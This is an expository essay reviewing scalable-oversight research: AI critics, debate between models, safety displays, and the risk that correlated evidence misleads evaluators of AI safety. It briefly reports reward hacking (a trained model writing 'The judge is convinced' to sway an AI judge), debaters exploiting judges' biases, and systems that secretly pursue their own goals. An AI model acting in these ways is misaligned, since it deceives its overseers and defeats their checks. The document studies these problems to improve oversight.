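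An earlier experiment had been more encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise copied the model's. On exam questions from many subjects, participants who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 compared with 5.6), and those who sent none did best.

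This strategy can produce a good score without any checking. Suppose a participant knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and guesses the rest from four options, which gives her about 55. The model is right on 70% of the questions she knows and 70% of those she doesn't. If she answers the 40 herself and copies the model on the other 60, she scores 82. But a better model that also knows those 40 answers would score 82 alone, and she would add nothing. (The numbers are invented.)

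Copying doesn't explain all of the earlier result. Participants also did better with the model on questions about long stories that they had no time to read in full. On those questions, the number of messages made no clear difference.

### Displays that show what is safe

A display can let an evaluator check a solution without reading an explanation. Researchers at Delft University of Technology tested one for air traffic control on 16 students and staff, who knew the task from earlier experiments but had never worked as controllers. The display draws a circle around an aircraft. Each point in the circle stands for a speed and direction the aircraft could take. Triangles cover the points that would bring it too close to other aircraft, and the rest of the circle is safe. A controller can see that a suggested manoeuvre is safe even if she would never have thought of it.

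The picture depends on accurate data. In some of the simulations, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its true one. This put its triangle in the wrong place and made some dangerous courses look safe. As a result, three of the four suggestions in these simulations were wrong. All the participants had the circles, but half could also click on a triangle to highlight the aircraft that caused it, or point at an aircraft to highlight its triangle.

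In complex traffic, participants with these links were better at finding the faulty aircraft and explaining the error, though the difference only just reached statistical significance. They also rejected more of the wrong suggestions, but this difference could have been due to chance, and both groups often accepted wrong ones. Both groups accepted most of the correct suggestions, so the links didn't clearly cause wrongful rejections. But in simpler traffic, participants with the links agreed less with the suggestions whether or not the data were faulty.

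The acceptances are hard to interpret because participants could steer an aircraft by hand only after the program had made a suggestion for it, and many accepted the suggestion just to get control and then changed the course. The researchers point out that a display of every safe option makes people more likely to prefer an option other than the one suggested. The display may therefore help a controller see that an unfamiliar solution is sound while making her less willing to use it.

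Participants also had to work out how to use the links. Only three of the eight participants with links discovered that the quickest way to look for an error was to click on the triangles near the suggested course. Two of those three rejected nearly all the wrong suggestions. This suggests that people may need training to benefit from a display, but the evidence is weak because one participant without links did about as well.

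*Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* recommends this kind of display for people who work with AI systems. It suits tasks whose limits are known in advance, such as keeping aircraft a required distance apart. A display for programmers could show every file that an AI system's code can change. But nobody knows how to draw the boundary around all sound mathematical proofs or research plans, so a display would help less with those.

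### AI critics and false alarms

An AI critic examines a solution and lists possible flaws. It should be most useful to people who can do the task, since confirming a suspected flaw is usually easier than finding it. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes an early experiment in which people found about 50% more flaws in short summaries when they saw an AI model's criticisms.

AI critics also report flaws that don't exist. In 2024, OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a model that reviews code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also invented some. People who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so they could evidently tell that some of its objections were wrong.

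How often a critic invents objections depends on the task. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a rate of at most 1.7% on one set of questions and 3% to 10.7% on a set of programming problems. The judges in these experiments were also AI models, and most of their mistakes were accepting answers they should have rejected.

Even a low rate of false alarms can mislead a reviewer when most solutions are sound. Suppose that 10 programs in 100 are flawed, and a critic flags 8 of them along with 10% of the sound ones. Of the 17 programs it flags, 9 are sound. A reviewer who trusts every flag will reject those 9, while one who gets used to false alarms may dismiss a real flaw. Reviewers may also check the 83 unflagged programs less carefully, and 2 of those are flawed.

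A critic's flags are harder to assess when the method is unfamiliar. For example, a critic might object that a pupil who subtracts by counting up "skipped the borrowing step". The pupil did skip it, but this isn't a flaw because counting up doesn't need borrowing. An evaluator who knows only borrowing might think the objection confirms her own doubts.

An evaluator can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, note that most oversight research checks whether judges correctly call a solution flawed, and much less checks whether they have found the real flaw. Their datasets include arguments that rightly call a program wrong but misidentify the error. A reviewer who believes such an argument judges that program correctly but may look for the wrong kind of error in the next one. The paper tests AI models, but researchers could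 use the same material to test whether critics help people understand a flaw or only persuade them that there is one.

One study gives good evidence that people can sometimes improve on an AI system's work even when they are worse at the task. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), a small AI model correctly answered 46.1% of a set of mathematics questions from Chinese university entrance exams, and people working alone did worse. People were right 53.1% of the time when they assessed the model's answers, and 56.3% when they assessed its criticisms of answers. They were still wrong on more than four questions in ten.

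### Debate and the disputed step

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides between them. This is meant to let her settle a large question by judging one small part of it. Suppose the two systems disagree about the total of 1,024 numbers. The judge asks each for the totals of the first and second halves, and checks that these add up to the overall total it gave. Since the overall totals differ, the systems must disagree about at least one half, so she picks a half they disagree about and repeats the process. After ten rounds they disagree about a single number, which she can look up.

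A judge wouldn't need to know an unfamiliar method if the debaters could always narrow a dispute about it to a step she understands. But to do that, one of them has to find the faulty step. In what researchers call an obfuscated argument, a long chain of reasoning contains a flaw that neither debater can locate, so the honest debater can say that the conclusion looks wrong but can't challenge a particular step.

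Trials with human judges have mostly tested a simpler task, in which people read short arguments about facts. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for several experiments on little-known scientific and technical developments, such as "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

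Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison called consultancy, a single AI system argues for an answer the researchers assign, which is right half the time. Accuracy there went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Debate therefore helped, but its judges started below the 50% expected from guessing, and more than half of their improvement only brought them up to that level.

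Combining verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues counted the votes of small groups, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% after them. Discussion among the judges after a debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards. Judges who put their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, so an organisation could act on those verdicts and send the rest to someone else.

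Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found a smaller improvement among 68 people who judged claims about COVID-19. The debaters, both GPT-4o, could cite sources, and the judges could question them. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, with consultancy. In the 140 sessions where the judge was right at first and the consultant argued for the wrong answer, the judge kept the right answer only 49% of the time.

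Real AI assistants usually give the answer they consider most likely, so they should be right more than half the time. The results of Rahman and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how debate would compare with such an assistant. Judges finished with the right answer in 183 of 218 sessions (84%) when the consultant was right, and in 86 of 230 (37%) when it was wrong. If people responded in the same way to a consultant that was right a share a of the time, their accuracy would be

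0.84a + 0.37(1 − a)

Once a is above about 0.7, this exceeds the 70% that debate achieved. With a good assistant, people might make fewer mistakes overall without debate. But an overseer's job is largely to catch the assistant's mistakes, and debate looks much better for that, at 70% against 37%, if judges do equally well whichever side is true. People who knew an assistant was usually right would probably also trust it more, and so catch even fewer of its mistakes.

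A preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, with 192 people, had a similar result. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for people who talked to it and 73% for people who also read its arguments for both answers. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a longer version of the paper, reading both arguments did improve accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published trial in which a method like debate gave human judges an overall advantage over a leading AI system that simply argued for its own answer.

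Judges can also be swayed by the more persuasive debater. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), some debaters exploited a common bias, for example by being wordy, and judges sided with them in 121 of 196 cases. Of the eight judges who based their decisions on inconsistencies in what the debaters said, only two sided with the debater exploiting the bias. The group is tiny, but evaluators could practise looking for inconsistencies.

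Debate may be more useful during training, where it is meant to give the AI system a reason to be accurate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested this with AI judges. Without an opponent, the model learned tricks such as writing "The judge is convinced" in its answers. With an opponent and a chance to reply, training under a weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as training under a stronger judge without the reply. It is uncertain how far these results apply to human judges, because Carro and colleagues found that debate helped human judges but had mixed effects on AI judges.

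### Teaching people the unfamiliar method

The most direct way to help an evaluator who doesn't know a method is to teach it to her. Lisa Schut and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal calculations for ideas that were rare in human games and that another AI system could learn from examples. Four grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these ideas, saw AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

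People at the top of a field can apparently learn something from an AI system's methods, even when the system never explains them in words. But the experiment had only four players and no comparison group to show how much they would have improved through practice alone. It also tested whether they could find AlphaZero's moves, not whether they could tell its good ideas from its mistakes, so a player who imitated AlphaZero uncritically would have improved too.

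Training teachers to understand pupils' methods is closer to what an evaluator needs. In a trial published in 1989, Thomas Carpenter, Elizabeth Fennema and colleagues randomly chose 20 of 40 first-grade teachers to attend a month-long workshop on how children solve addition and subtraction problems. In the following school year, these teachers listened more than the other 20 to how their pupils solved problems, and knew more about the methods that individual pupils used. So evaluators can acquire this knowledge within weeks.

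A similar workshop on one AI model's habits could soon be out of date, but general ways of testing a method should stay useful longer. For instance, replacing 3 with 4 in the backwards proof about divisibility exposes the mistake no matter who wrote the proof.

### When the evidence shares an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues raise the most serious objection to relying on help. Their objection concerns research that has no clear test of success and that people misjudge systematically. Their main example is deciding, from a large body of experiments, whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals. Developers can't safely find out by giving the system a chance to do serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence. If experts approve an assessment of that evidence, their approval shows only that the assessment convinced them. An assistant trained to make people's verdicts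 look better to other people would have the same weakness.

Breaking the work into parts, as debate does, only partly solves this. Some of the parts still take difficult judgement, such as deciding how far the results of an experiment on one model apply to another. The evaluator also has to put the parts back together. That is easy for the 1,024 numbers, because the subtotals add up to the total, but the evaluator can't simply add up pieces of evidence that could all be wrong for the same reason.

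Independent checks would help a great deal. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes that people accept an AI system's claim only if it passes a set of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If five independent checks each miss a false claim 20% of the time, all five will miss it only about 0.03% of the time. However, five checks that share a blind spot may catch no more false claims than one would.

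Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that suggest a system is safe but all depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave. To illustrate how much this could matter with invented numbers, suppose the system has a 50% chance of being unsafe before anyone does the research. A study always has a reassuring result if the system is safe, and has one half the time if it is unsafe. If the studies are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the chance that the system is unsafe to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%.

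Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case every study will be reassuring whether or not the system is safe. The chance that an unsafe system passes all ten is then 0.1 + 0.9/1,024, or about 0.101. After ten reassuring results, the chance that the system is unsafe is

0.101/(1 + 0.101) ≈ 9.2%

This is more than 90 times the earlier figure, even though none of the ten studies contains a mistake. Another ten studies based on the same theory would reduce the new figure only to 9.1%. With the help of excellent critics, an evaluator could judge every paper correctly and still be far too confident in the conclusion.

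The best reply is that an assistant can also look for assumptions that the studies share, which people can then test. If a new experiment reduced the chance that the theory is wrong from 10% to 1%, the chance that the system is unsafe would fall to about 1.1%. That experiment would reduce the chance far more than ten more studies of the old kind. Experts who review the evidence unaided also have to combine it, so the fair comparison is between their judgement with help and without it.

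Bowkis and colleagues accept part of this view. They write that breaking a task into parts is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, though they don't know how often that is true of alignment research. They also suggest having AI agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which would leave people with less evidence to combine. They propose testing whether such help works by giving non-experts tasks that experts can judge, as in sandwiching, or research problems that people solved after the AI system's training data ends.

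The reply works only if someone notices the assumption. An assistant built from the same model as the research agents is a poor choice for this because it is likely to make the same assumptions. One from another developer may do better, but it could share the assumption if it learned from much the same text.
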